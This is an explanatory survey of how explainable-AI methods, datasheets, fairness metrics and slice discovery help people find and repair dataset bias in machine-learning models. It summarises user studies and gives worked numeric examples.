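# Explainable AI for Finding and Fixing Dataset Bias

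## Dataset bias and what explanations can reveal about it

Dataset bias is any systematic flaw in training data that makes a machine-learning model treat some groups or cases wrongly. A model derives its rule from examples, so flaws in the examples carry over into the rule. For instance, a skin-disease classifier trained on few photographs of dark skin will diagnose dark-skinned patients less accurately. Explainable AI covers methods that make a model's workings, or the data behind it, easier for people to understand. Its advocates often recommend these methods for finding and repairing dataset bias. How much they can help depends a good deal on the kind of flaw.

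### The main forms of dataset bias

Suresh and Guttag (2019) describe two engineers in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. One builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more photographs of women until the dataset has equal numbers of women and men, and the detector improves. Her colleague's model learns from human ratings of job candidates and rarely predicts that a woman is suitable. He also collects more records of women, but nothing changes. The ratings were a distorted proxy for actual qualification, so collecting more of them added more of the same distortion.

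The smile detector was affected by representation bias, in which some groups have too few examples in the training data. Careless collection can cause it, as when a dataset gathered through a smartphone app misses older and poorer people, who are less likely to own smartphones. Even a perfectly random sample can have this bias, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of the sample, and that may be too little for a model to learn from.

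The job-candidate model suffered from a biased label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) defines label bias as systematic error in the recorded outcome when the outcome of interest can't be observed directly. Courts, for example, use arrests as a proxy for crime, and hospitals use the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care. A biased label can make a harmful feature look useful. If police patrol some neighbourhoods heavily, but where people live has little to do with whether they offend, adding neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

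A spurious signal is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. A model that relies on one has taken a shortcut. The standard example is a classifier that tells water birds from land birds by the background of the photograph. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces these signals to two origins. Some exist in the world, since water birds do spend more time near water. Others come from how people assembled the data, as when only the water-bird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The survey also notes that whether a signal is spurious depends on the task. If the aim were to sort birds by habitat, the classifier should use the background rather than the plumage. Someone who knows the field therefore has to judge which signals are spurious, because the data alone cannot show it.

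Proxy features are the hardest of the four to judge. A proxy feature stands in for a protected attribute, such as race or sex, because the two are correlated. In a segregated city, for example, a postcode carries much of the information in a race column that the developers deleted. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) discuss this as redundant encoding in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*. Unlike a hospital's stamp on an X-ray, a proxy feature may also be relevant to the task. Income helps predict whether a borrower will repay, but it may also correlate with race.

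Real datasets mix these forms of bias. Under-representation can create spurious correlations between a sensitive characteristic and other features, according to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). For example, if a collection of scans includes almost no healthy patients from one hospital, that group is under-represented and the data falsely link the hospital to disease.

### Measuring representation

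Representation bias is the one form that simple counting can expose, with no model involved. Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues (2025), in *Explanatory Debiasing*, who tested a tool for repairing such bias with 35 healthcare experts, use two measures. The representation rate of a group is its number of examples divided by that of the largest group for the same variable:

r(g) = n(g) / max(n(1), …, n(k))

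Here n(g) is the number of examples in group g, and k is the number of groups. Coverage depends only on whether n(g) reaches a set minimum. In the paper's example, a dataset of 900 patients is sorted by the severity of a condition, and the minimum is 200 per group.

| Severity | Patients | Representation rate | Reaches 200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 500/500 = 1.0 | Yes |
| Moderate | 150 | 150/500 = 0.3 | No |
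| Severe | 250 | 250/500 = 0.5 | Yes |

Moderate cases fall 50 patients short of the minimum for coverage. Severe cases meet it, although they are only half as common as mild ones. The two measures diverge further as a dataset grows. With ten times as many patients in the same proportions, the moderate group would still have a rate of 0.3, but its 1,500 patients would be well above the minimum.

In *Representation Bias in Data*, Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2022) apply the rate to a whole dataset by requiring the ratio between any two groups to reach a threshold. In a dataset of 1,000 men and women, a threshold of 0.8 requires at least 445 members of the smaller group, while a coverage minimum of 100 requires only 100. The rate is the stricter standard. It is sometimes impossible to meet, because a sample cannot both mirror a lopsided population and have groups of similar size. They report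 rules of thumb for the coverage minimum of about 30 examples, or 20 to 50 for each minority subgroup, but say that the right figure depends on the application.

A low count of training examples does not prove harm. Shahbazi and colleagues describe an experiment in which classifiers learned whether a point on a picture lay inside the outline of a cat. When the experimenters deleted the training points around one ear, the learned outline went straight past it, and the classifiers missed 54% of the cat's points in that region, against less than 5% over the whole picture. When they deleted a patch far from the outline, performance there differed from the rest by only about 4%. Small groups matter most near the boundary between classes, and only error rates can show whether the model has learned that boundary badly.

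### The families of explanation

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that can serve as an example for all the families. A hospital is about to deploy a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital tag in the images, but the engineer in charge does not know this.

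She might begin with feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature or pixel contributed to a prediction. For images, the scores usually form a heat map, called a saliency map. The simplest method computes the gradient, which is how sharply the model's output changes when each pixel changes slightly. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single input, and the engineer reads the simple model instead. SHAP also uses a local approximation, and divides the prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. In this case, a good attribution would highlight the tag.

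A concept-based explanation measures how much a prediction depends on a human-named concept, such as stripes. TCAV is the best-known method. The engineer would have to supply "hospital tag" as a concept, so she would already have to suspect the tag.

A training-point ranking would show her the training X-rays that most influenced a given prediction. Influence functions, the usual technique, estimate how much each training example affected the model's error on that case. If many of the top-ranked images carried the tag, she might notice.

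A counterfactual explanation shows what change to the input would change the prediction. Here, it shows the same knee without the tag, which the model classifies as healthy.

The remaining two approaches examine groups of examples rather than single predictions. Data-centric explanations describe the training data, including its sources, group sizes and distributions, and might reveal that nearly all the arthritic knees came from one hospital. The other approach uses slices, which are subsets of the data whose members share some property and on which the model may do worse. In this example, the relevant slice would be arthritic knees without a tag, which the model would tend to miss. A slice shows where the errors occur, but the investigator still has to work out their cause.

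### Why the form of bias matters

An explanation of a model can reveal a shortcut, because the model responds to something present in the input. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted photographs of birds onto sky and photographs of dogs onto bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell the two animals apart. The network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the shortcut. They compared the heat maps of 15 attribution methods with a reference map of what the network did with the background alone. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. Scores were lower against a cruder reference, which assigned all relevance to the background and none to the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08.

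The same methods were little help in finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. They then compared two heat maps for the same image, one from a model trained with its correct label and one from a model trained with the wrong label. The similarity between the maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so they were too alike for a viewer to tell which label was wrong.

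Those errors were random, whereas a biased label errs in one direction, which can be even harder to see. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant et al., 2025) discusses a model that predicts healthcare costs equally well for Black and White patients, so its error rates look fair. But costs understate the needs of Black patients, whom the health system has historically underserved, so a programme that allocates care by predicted cost gives them too little. The paper's method estimates how much data a model needs to learn each group. Among patients at high risk by total cost, the estimates for Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4. With the number of active chronic conditions as the label, there was no significant difference. This comparison was possible only because the dataset included a second, better outcome.

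A heat map highlights parts of an image, and no part corresponds to patients missing from the training data. Suppose the knee model was trained on almost nobody under 40. A heat map for a 30-year-old's knee may mark the joint, as it does for older patients, and the diagnosis may still be wrong. If ages were recorded, a table of training patients by age would expose the gap. Error rates by age would also expose it if the test data include enough young patients.

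Proxy features make attributions easy to misread. An attribution may give race a score near zero while the model uses postcode as a proxy for it. Deck and colleagues warn that some authors take a low score for a sensitive feature as a guarantee of equal outcomes between groups. A low score does not guarantee this, and LIME and SHAP do not account for correlations between features.

### From trace to repair

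Even a perfect trace does not fix a bias by itself. The explanation has to show a sign of the bias, a person has to notice it, interpret it correctly and choose a suitable repair, and the repair has to work. In the arthritis case, the engineer must look at a tagged image, recognise that the bright patch is a stamp with no medical meaning, and decide whether to crop the tags, gather X-rays from other hospitals or retrain the model in some other way. Then she must check that the new model ignores the tag and has not become worse at reading knee X-rays.

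The process can fail at any step. The engineer with the job-candidate model noticed a real disparity but chose the wrong remedy. Suresh and Guttag explain his failure by distinguishing the sampling of people from the measurement of their features and labels. Changing who is in the dataset cannot fix errors in what it records about them.

People who notice a problem may also fail to reject the model firmly. Alongside their 2020 experiment with birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a dog-breed classifier. Most of those who saw heat maps from the model with the background shortcut said the maps did not highlight what they expected, but they did not clearly reject the model. On a scale from 1 (definitely do not recommend) to 5 (definitely recommend), its median rating was 2 with two of the attribution methods, compared with 4 for a sound model. With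 the third method, both models had a median of 3.

Much of the literature skips these steps. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023), a review, concludes that explainable AI "strongly supports the fairness principle". *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), another review, moves within one sentence from uncovering bias to ensuring fair decisions. Deck and colleagues looked for such statements in 175 articles and grouped them into seven claims. The broadest is that explanations help to achieve fairness in general. Five others are that explanations let people report unfairness, trace its sources, mitigate it, judge fairness for themselves, or adjust a model to their own idea of fairness. The last is that explanations make people perceive a system as fairer.

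They found that many of these claims were vague, gave no reason for pursuing the chosen kind of fairness, or did not match what the methods can do. For example, an increase in perceived fairness is desirable only if the system deserves the higher rating. They ask anyone who makes such a claim to specify the method, the kind of fairness, the mechanism and the people who benefit.

Their survey weighs arguments but runs no experiments, and its database search dates from September 2022. It allows that where people know which features are legitimate, attributions may help them check whether a model relies on those features. This describes the case of a visible shortcut rather well. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) goes further in its criticism, arguing that explanations computed from outside a model cannot reliably certify its fairness and treating explanations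 as a possible source of bias themselves.

### What counts as evidence that explanations help

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, but could identify only 128 (0.7%) that tested explanations on people. Their keywords surely missed some, but even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. In many of the 128, researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared the method with an obviously defective alternative.

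To test convincingly whether explanations help people find dataset bias, researchers need a bias they know is present, which usually means planting one. They also need a comparison group that works without explanations, since people may spot a bad model from its predictions alone. Finally, they must measure what people found as well as how they felt, because an explanation can raise confidence without improving judgement.

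Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, set out four task designs from earlier work:

- **Identify and trust.** Participants see a faulty model's predictions with explanations, and a control group sees the predictions only. Researchers record whether people can name the wrong reason behind the predictions and whether they would trust the model.
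- **Model comparison.** Participants see explanations from two models with similar validation scores, one of them faulty, and pick the one they prefer.
- **Identify and improve.** Participants remove features or annotate explanations, and researchers measure how much the model's test performance changes as a result.
- **Data contamination.** Researchers corrupt part of the training data, for instance by flipping 10% of the labels. They count how many corrupted examples the explanations help to uncover and how much the model gains from relabelling them.

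Model comparison is the most artificial of these, since engineers rarely have an unbiased version of the faulty model to compare it with. Identify and improve comes closest to covering the full process, from finding a trace of bias to repairing the model, but it needs suitable test data. If the test set contains the same shortcut as the training set, a successful repair can lower the model's test score.

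Planting a bias also takes care. Idahl and colleagues call the planted signal a decoy and insist on checking that the model has learned it. They criticise an earlier decoy that inserted the word "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones, because the broken grammar makes it obvious to anyone who reads a few examples. Their own version deletes every negative review that contains the word "movie", so that the word predicts a positive review. The resulting model's accuracy on test reviews with that word fell to 47.5%, no better than chance, which confirmed that it had learned the decoy.

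Fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contained the word "movie", so someone who inspected 20 at random would have slightly less than an even chance of seeing it. Idahl and colleagues see a weakness in much of the earlier research, where experimenters tend to show participants only cases in which the fault is visible. An explanation method can therefore do well in the laboratory and be of little use to an engineer who does not know where to look.

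The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues meets most of these demands. They took images without the planted signal, added it, and measured how often the model switched to the class associated with the signal. They counted a model as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal they tested. They then randomly assigned 200 participants to be told about possible spurious signals or not, and included a condition without explanations. Their main measure was how willing participants were to recommend the model, along with their reason, which is closer to a measure of trust than of whether participants discovered the signal.

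Who takes part in a study also matters. Suh and colleagues found that many studies recruited college students to evaluate tools meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists, and that 13 of the 128 did not report how many people took part. A data scientist may know how to retrain the arthritis model but not which marks on an X-ray are clinically meaningful, while a radiologist may dismiss the tag at a glance but be unable to change the model.

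## Showing people what the training data contain

A person can look for dataset bias by reading a data-centric explanation, without examining the model. Such explanations can expose representation bias directly, but they cover only the data, so the reader has to work out what the model will do.

### What the explanations disclose

Most data-centric explanations derive from the datasheet, a form of documentation that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. A dataset's creators answer a standard list of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. Datasheets are intended for developers, who often train models on data that someone else gathered.

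Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, adapted the datasheet for people who use a system or receive its decisions. Their version has five parts. Collection covers how many examples there are, where they came from and how people labelled them. Demographics is mostly bar charts of attributes such as gender, race or country. The other three parts cover recommended uses, general information and potential issues, such as known errors in the data. Each part opens to show questions with short answers. An entry on a facial-expression dataset, for example, explains that an operator judged each expression from the face and the context of the photograph.

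The same facts can also be presented as a data story, which is a continuous narrative, or as a snapshot, which is a sample of the training examples with their labels. A bar chart can show how many faces there are of each race, whereas someone looking at a snapshot has to think of counting them that way.

### From a group's share to a model's errors

Suppose a chart shows that Black people appear in 5% of the training images for a face-recognition system. The system may well fail Black people, but the chart alone does not establish that it will.

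The number of examples matters as well as the percentage, and 5% of a million images may be plenty. A participant in Anik and Bunt's study who had no machine-learning background remarked that a perfect gender balance would mean little in a sample of 100 people. Underrepresentation also matters only if the group differs from the others in a way that affects the task. Skin tone, for example, affects how a camera records a face but not how a scanner reads a typed form. Developers may also have given rare examples extra weight during training, which a description of the raw data will not show.

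The opposite inference, from a balanced chart to a fair model, is at least as risky. Consider an invented dataset for a system that recognises emotions:

| | White faces | Black faces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sad | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Each race supplies half of the images, so both have a representation rate of 1.0 and a chart of racial composition would look balanced. But a model could ignore expressions, label every white face happy and every Black face sad, and be right for 190 of the 200 images. It would mislabel happy Black people as sad. Only a breakdown by race and emotion together would show this problem.

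Charts that show one variable at a time can hide missing groups. For example, a dataset of 50 white women and 50 Black men is evenly split by sex and by race but contains no Black women.

### Laypeople and racially skewed data

Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, tested whether laypeople notice this kind of pattern. Their three online experiments, with 769 participants in total, used a prototype that was supposed to recognise emotions from faces. Two of the three researchers work at Penn State, whose summary, *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, describes the designs. In one experiment, the happy faces in the training data were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. In another, some participants saw only white faces in both categories.

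The last experiment compared five sets of training data:

- happy white faces and sad Black faces
- happy Black faces and sad white faces
- white faces only
- Black faces only
- faces with no link between race and emotion

The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. Across the three experiments, most reported no bias. Some participants also saw the system read white faces correctly and misread Black ones, and this persuaded people that it was biased. Chen said that people who see such results ignore the characteristics of the training data and judge by the outcome.

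Most participants in the first two experiments were white, so the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants for the last one. Black participants were more likely than white participants to perceive bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

Sundar was surprised that people missed the link between race and emotion "even when it was staring them in the face". Some participants may have seen the pattern but not expected it to affect how the system treats people, which was what the question asked about. This explanation seems likelier for the all-white data, because it is hard to believe that people failed to notice that every face was white. They may not have considered how the system would handle anyone else. Participants missed the bias even though the researchers had asked directly about racial equality, a hint that someone who comes across the same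 images on a product's website doesn't get.

An earlier study, *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (Chen and Sundar, 2023), had a similar result. Its participants could not tell racially balanced training data from imbalanced data, and rated both as equally biased. People do seem to notice signs of diversity when an interface draws attention to them. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people, links cues about the racial diversity of the data or its labellers to higher expectations of fairness and more trust. The designs differ too much for a strict comparison, but together the findings suggest that diversity reassures people more readily than its absence worries them.

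### Accurate labels and trust in a biased system

Chen and Sundar's own experiment was about label quality. They showed 430 people, about 80% of them white, a snapshot of happy and sad faces from the supposed training data of a similar system. Half of the participants saw only correct labels, while the rest saw a set in which half of the labels were wrong. They then randomly assigned people to see no results from the system, four correct classifications, or a racially biased set in which the system classified two white faces correctly and two Black faces incorrectly. They also varied whether participants watched someone else label images or did some labelling themselves, but this made no significant difference.

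People easily told correct labels from faulty ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated the accuracy of the correct set at 6.10 and that of the faulty set at 1.77. They also noticed the bias in the results, rating the system's racial bias at 4.07 on average after the biased set and 1.70 after the correct one.

The researchers wanted to know whether good labels make the data seem credible, and whether that credibility then carries over into trust. Correct labels raised the credibility rating by 3.15 points out of seven. Each additional point of credibility went with 0.63 points more "behavioural trust", meaning willingness to act on the system's output. The effect of labels on trust by way of credibility is the product of the two:

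3.15 × 0.63 ≈ 1.98 points

For cognitive trust, which is belief in the system's competence, the corresponding figure was 0.66. This effect disappeared among people who had seen the biased results, whose cognitive trust was about 3.6 whether or not they found the data credible. Among people who saw no results, it rose from 3.37 at low credibility to 5.62 at high.

Behavioural trust was more persistent. Even after the biased results, correct labels raised it by 1.4 to 1.8 points through credibility, so people could lose confidence in the system's competence and still be more willing to follow it because its data had looked good. This is worrying because accurate labels are no evidence of fairness. For example, every face in a dataset can be labelled correctly even if none of the faces are Black.

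The finding is limited because participants only said they were willing to follow the system and never had the chance to do so. They saw just two errors, which Chen and Sundar suggest they may have dismissed as a one-time mistake. The researchers did not assign credibility at random, so its link with trust is only a correlation. They nevertheless recommend snapshots to make users more alert to bias, but every participant saw a snapshot, so the experiment cannot show whether snapshots have this effect.

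### Charts, questions and stories

Anik and Bunt's results are more encouraging, though their evidence is of a different kind. Of their 27 participants, nine had some training or experience in machine learning, eight had a background only in computing or engineering, and ten had neither. Each participant read explanations for four fictional systems. The data for bail decisions and facial-expression recognition had lopsided demographics, small samples and a record of past problems, which the researchers call red flags. The data for university admissions and speech recognition were fairly balanced.

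Participants gave lower ratings to the systems with red flags. Median trust was 26.5 on a scale from 6 to 42, compared with 31 for the balanced pair, and median fairness was 17.5 on a scale from 4 to 28, compared with 22.5. Ratings did not differ significantly by expertise, but with only eight to ten people in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference. In interviews, 18 of the 27 participants named demographics as the most influential part of the explanation, and 12 said that the charts showed them possible biases clearly.

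This evidence is weaker than it looks because of how the study was designed. The red flags always came with the same two systems, so some of the distrust may reflect unease about algorithms that decide on bail. There was also no comparison group without explanations. The explanations listed past problems outright, so participants did not have to infer that something was wrong. This may largely explain why they did better than the people who looked at faces in the emotion-recognition experiments. They also saw percentages and spent about half an hour on the four explanations and the questionnaires.

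Some participants drew their own inferences. One in the machine-learning group noticed that most applicants in the admissions data were Canadian and predicted that the model would favour Canadians. The researchers had classed that dataset as balanced, but balance depends on which variable is examined, and this participant was thinking about how an applicant from India would fare. Having an explanation at all increased five other participants' trust, whatever its content.

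Trust ratings do not show whether people can say what is wrong with a dataset. In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2024) therefore asked 39 people to criticise an automated hiring system after reading about its training data. One group read the information as a data story, and the other got it as a list of questions and opened only the answers they wanted to read. Two coders then assessed the critiques for accuracy, range of issues, biases identified and depth of reasoning.

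In *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, Anik reports that the form of the explanation affected both the emphasis and the accuracy of people's critiques. Those who read the explanation as a story connected several issues and drew conclusions that went beyond the text. Those who read it as questions and answers wrote more precise, factual criticisms and felt more in control, but they looked into what they already suspected and missed problems they did not know to ask about, which is a serious drawback for finding an unknown bias. Both groups knew that their job was to find fault, so the study does not show whether either form would alert a reader who was not looking for problems.

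More detail can evidently make readers feel that they understand a dataset better without making them better at criticising it. In an experiment with 32 people, Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, found that detailed explanations increased perceived trust, fairness and understanding, but also mental effort. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, Anik reports that detail presented all at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than a summary did. Detail was more useful when people could reveal it in stages.

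### Engineers with datasheets

Unlike these users, engineers can change the data or refuse to use them. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 machine-learning engineers, eight of them students, a brief from a fictional chain of jewellery stores. The chain wanted software to detect faces in its stores and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Boyd also gave them 171 photographs, supposedly a random sample of the training data. About 89% showed people who appeared white, and 71% showed men.

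Boyd randomly chose 11 of the engineers to receive a datasheet as well. All the engineers spent about 25 minutes thinking aloud as they planned their approach. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues. This design separates engineers who noticed a problem on their own from those who needed a prompt.

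| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With datasheet (11) | Without datasheet (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the ethics question | 1 | 3 |
| After the ethics question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The one engineer who never raised an issue was also the only one who left the datasheet unread.

Engineers with a datasheet noticed ethical issues unprompted more often than those without one, but in groups this small a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in five. The gap also covers every kind of ethical issue, including privacy. Almost as many engineers without a datasheet (four) as with one (five) brought up biased training data unprompted. Boyd's datasheet stated that the source of the images was heavily male and white, yet more than half of the engineers who received it did not mention the bias until the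 interview, if they mentioned it at all. Boyd points out that some may have noticed the bias and thought it irrelevant to the task. Even so, engineers are unlikely to fix a bias they consider irrelevant.

Only one engineer in each group first raised an issue while looking at the photographs. Another, who had no datasheet, mentioned a well-known project on bias in facial recognition before opening the photographs, then judged them "almost uniformly distributed". Four engineers raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. Two were concerned about consent, and the other two began to wonder about bias while reading factual answers about where the images came from and how the creators had sampled them. Boyd takes this as some support for the idea that plain facts about a dataset can prompt ethical reflection without any question about ethics.

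Asking directly worked better than either. By the end of the interview, all 12 engineers without a datasheet had named at least one issue, and Boyd suggests that asking engineers from time to time could greatly improve recognition. Laypeople in the emotion-recognition experiments were also asked directly, and most saw nothing wrong. The comparison somewhat favors the engineers, who could name any issue and had studied the material for much longer. They also took part in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Racial bias in policing was constantly in the news, and researchers had already documented racial errors in facial recognition, so this bias was easier to recognize than a less well-known one would have been.

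The engineers disagreed about how to correct the imbalance. When interviewed about changing the mix of people in the data, four wanted equal numbers from each group. Four wanted the data to match the stores' locations or customers, two the population of the United States, and one the population of criminals. Only two, one of whom also wanted to match the customers, aimed for a mix that would make the system similarly accurate for every group. They would have to test the model on each group to know whether they had succeeded, because a description of the training data can't show how accurate the model is.

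## Showing people which groups a model serves worse

Developers can test a model on each group to check whether it works equally well for all of them, and some tools display the results for other people to inspect. The simplest of these tools compare how the model treats groups that someone has named in advance, such as women or people over 54. Slice discovery searches the test data for groups that nobody has named in advance.

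### Measuring the difference between named groups

A fairness metric is a number that shows how equally a model treats people. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have proposed 109 of them. An invented job site can illustrate the most common metrics. It has 600 male and 400 female candidates, and its model suggests a vacancy to 300 of the men and 140 of the women.

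Statistical parity compares the rates at which groups receive a favourable outcome, and a difference of zero means parity. Here the rates are 50% for men and 35% for women, a gap of 15 percentage points. Some tools instead compare each group with the overall rate, which is 44% here, so women are 9 points below it.

Disparate impact is a ratio, which divides a group's rate by that of the best-treated group:

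35% / 50% = 0.7

People commonly treat a ratio below 0.8, a threshold associated with US law, as a sign of discrimination. The ratio can look alarming even when the gap looks trivial. If the model suggested the vacancy to 2% of men and 1% of women, the gap would be one percentage point and the ratio would be 0.5.

Consistency measures whether similar people get the same result. For each candidate, the tool finds a set number of people with the most similar records and calculates what share of them received the same recommendation. If four of the five people most similar to a woman received the same recommendation as she did, her score is 0.8. A group's score is the average of its members' scores. A high score does not rule out bias against a whole group. For example, a model might reject everyone with a career break, most of whom are women. Their records are similar and they all get the same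 recommendation, so their consistency is high.

Counterfactual fairness concerns whether a person's result would change if a protected attribute were different. In the simplest test, the tool changes "female" to "male" in each woman's record, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. If the recommendation changes for only 8 of the 400 women (2%), the model makes little direct use of gender, but it may still rely on a proxy feature such as career breaks.

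Unlike these four metrics, equal opportunity takes account of who is suited to the job, because it compares rates among qualified people only. If 300 of the men and 140 of the women are qualified, and the model suggests the vacancy to 240 of those men and 112 of those women, both rates are 80%. The model then satisfies equal opportunity, although its disparate impact is still 0.7. However, the records of who is qualified may contain label bias, which would make the equal rates less reassuring.

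Someone therefore has to decide which metric matters, and for which groups. Luo and colleagues asked 26 people without AI expertise to make these decisions for a credit-rating model. The participants wanted to protect many more features than the law does, and they chose different metrics for different features. They also set stricter thresholds than experts usually do. Only two of the dataset's 20 features, age and gender, were legally protected, so a display limited to those two would have omitted much of what the participants cared about.

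Asking laypeople to choose metrics assumes that they understand them. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two online surveys. In the first, which used scenarios about hiring, employee awards and judging a student's art project, 147 people averaged 6.2 out of 9 on questions about statistical parity. The second covered only hiring but added equal opportunity and a related rule, and 349 people averaged 53%. Those with a university degree scored 14 percentage points higher than those who had not finished high school. People's confidence that they could apply the fairness rule was related to their scores in the first survey but not in the second.

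### What HR employees and job seekers made of a dashboard

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both understanding and the ability to find a bias. They worked with human resources staff to design FairAware, a dashboard that shows how a job-matching model treats different groups.

The researchers generated records for 10,000 imaginary candidates and planted biases that HR employees had described in interviews. Women had two fewer skills on average and a 15% higher probability of a gap in their employment history. Candidates aged 54 and over also had two fewer skills. Candidates who did not speak the local language were slightly less likely to have higher education. The model scored candidates by the share of a vacancy's required skills they had. Skills came from a pool of 18, so having two fewer lowers the expected score by about 2/18,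 or 0.11.

FairAware displays statistical parity, disparate impact, consistency and counterfactual fairness under friendlier names, and combines them into an overall fairness score. Its home page lists the three groups with the worst scores. Users can look up other groups, including combinations such as women aged 18 to 33, and change how much each metric counts. They can also open a graph of how the attributes influence one another.

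The participants were 35 HR employees, who are domain experts, and 35 job seekers. They completed a tutorial of about nine minutes, took a test of their understanding, spent about 17 minutes on three tasks, and retook the test. In the first task, they picked the attribute they thought most important and named the group that suffered the most bias on it.

Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group, 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" when they should have said "women", and 14 gave wrong answers. Only four of the wrong answers named the wrong group, and most of the others were too vague. HR employees and job seekers did not differ significantly on this or on any measure of understanding, though a study this small could easily miss a modest difference.

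Time on task was the only significant predictor of success that Verheyden and colleagues found (p = 0.011), and people who spent longer were more likely to be right. Successful participants were also younger on average, but the researchers treat this as a modest effect. Test scores, mental workload and how well participants felt they understood did not predict who succeeded.

Understanding of the metrics was poor throughout. The median test score rose from 39.6% before the tasks to 43.2% afterwards, a gain of less than half a mark out of 12.5. Some of that gain may come from answering the same questions twice. How well people felt they understood correlated more strongly with how comfortable they said they were with fairness metrics (0.51) and graphs (0.44) than with their test scores (0.26).

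The participants' knowledge was fragile. After the tasks, 43 people chose the correct meaning of a disparate impact of 0.75 from a list, but 16 of them scored zero when asked to explain the metric in their own words, even though the list was still on the screen. The direction of the scale is also easy to confuse. Verheyden and colleagues write at one point that a high ratio indicates unfairness, when by their own definition a low one does.

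### Why finding the worst group is not enough

People could succeed at the first task without understanding the metrics because FairAware interprets them for the user. It converts all four to a common scale, colours the results like traffic lights and puts the worst groups on the home page, so a user only needs to look for the lowest score.

Knowing which group a model serves worse is not enough to choose a repair. In the planted data, women receive fewer suggestions because their records list fewer skills. The matching score doesn't use gender, so deleting the gender column would change nothing. Collecting more records of women with the same shortfall would not help either, just as more ratings did not help the engineer with the job-candidate model. The fairness score is the same whether women tend to leave out skills they have or employers have denied them training. In the first case, a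 better application form might correct the data. In the second, the records are accurate and the cause lies outside the dataset.

A bad repair can improve the metric. In the job-site example, the developers could suggest the vacancy to 20 more women at random. The women's rate would rise to 40% and their disparate impact to 0.8, which meets the threshold, but the model would be no better at recognising suitable women.

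FairAware's third task came closest to this kind of diagnosis. Participants had to work out which other attributes might have influenced the bias they had found. Only 10 of the 70 used the graph built for that purpose. Seven people called the graph the most helpful part of the dashboard, but only two of them had used it for the task.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether FairAware helped anyone find a bias. A plain table of suggestion rates might have worked as well or better. Some participants may not have needed a display, because they chose the attribute themselves and the planted biases were familiar. Someone who picked gender could have answered "women" without looking at the data. Researchers could test both possibilities by planting a bias that people do not expect, such as one against men, and giving some participants a simpler display.

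### Finding groups that nobody named

Dashboards of this kind need a column for each attribute. A collection of street photographs has no column for snow, so if a car's vision system misses stop signs in snowy weather, no comparison of named groups will reveal it. Slice discovery tries to find such groups in five steps:

1. The developer runs each test image through a neural network and keeps a list of the network's internal numbers, called a vector. Images with similar content tend to have similar vectors.
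2. An algorithm gathers images with similar vectors into clusters. Some algorithms also use the model's errors at this stage, so that a cluster contains images that look alike and on which the model fails in the same way.
3. The algorithm ranks the clusters by error and returns the worst ones as slices.
4. A person looks at the images in a slice and describes what they have in common, for example "stop signs in snow".
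5. Someone finds other images that fit the description and measures the model's accuracy on them.

The test images should be separate from the training data. As *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains, deep-learning models often fit their training data almost perfectly, so their few mistakes there are a poor guide to how they will do on new cases.

The choice of ranking rule affects which problems a person sees. PlaneSpot, one of the better-known algorithms, ranks each cluster by its error rate multiplied by its number of errors. A cluster of 50 images with 30 errors scores 0.6 × 30 = 18, while a cluster of 10 images with 9 errors scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The larger cluster comes first although the model is more reliable on it, so a small group that the model serves very badly can rank far down the list.

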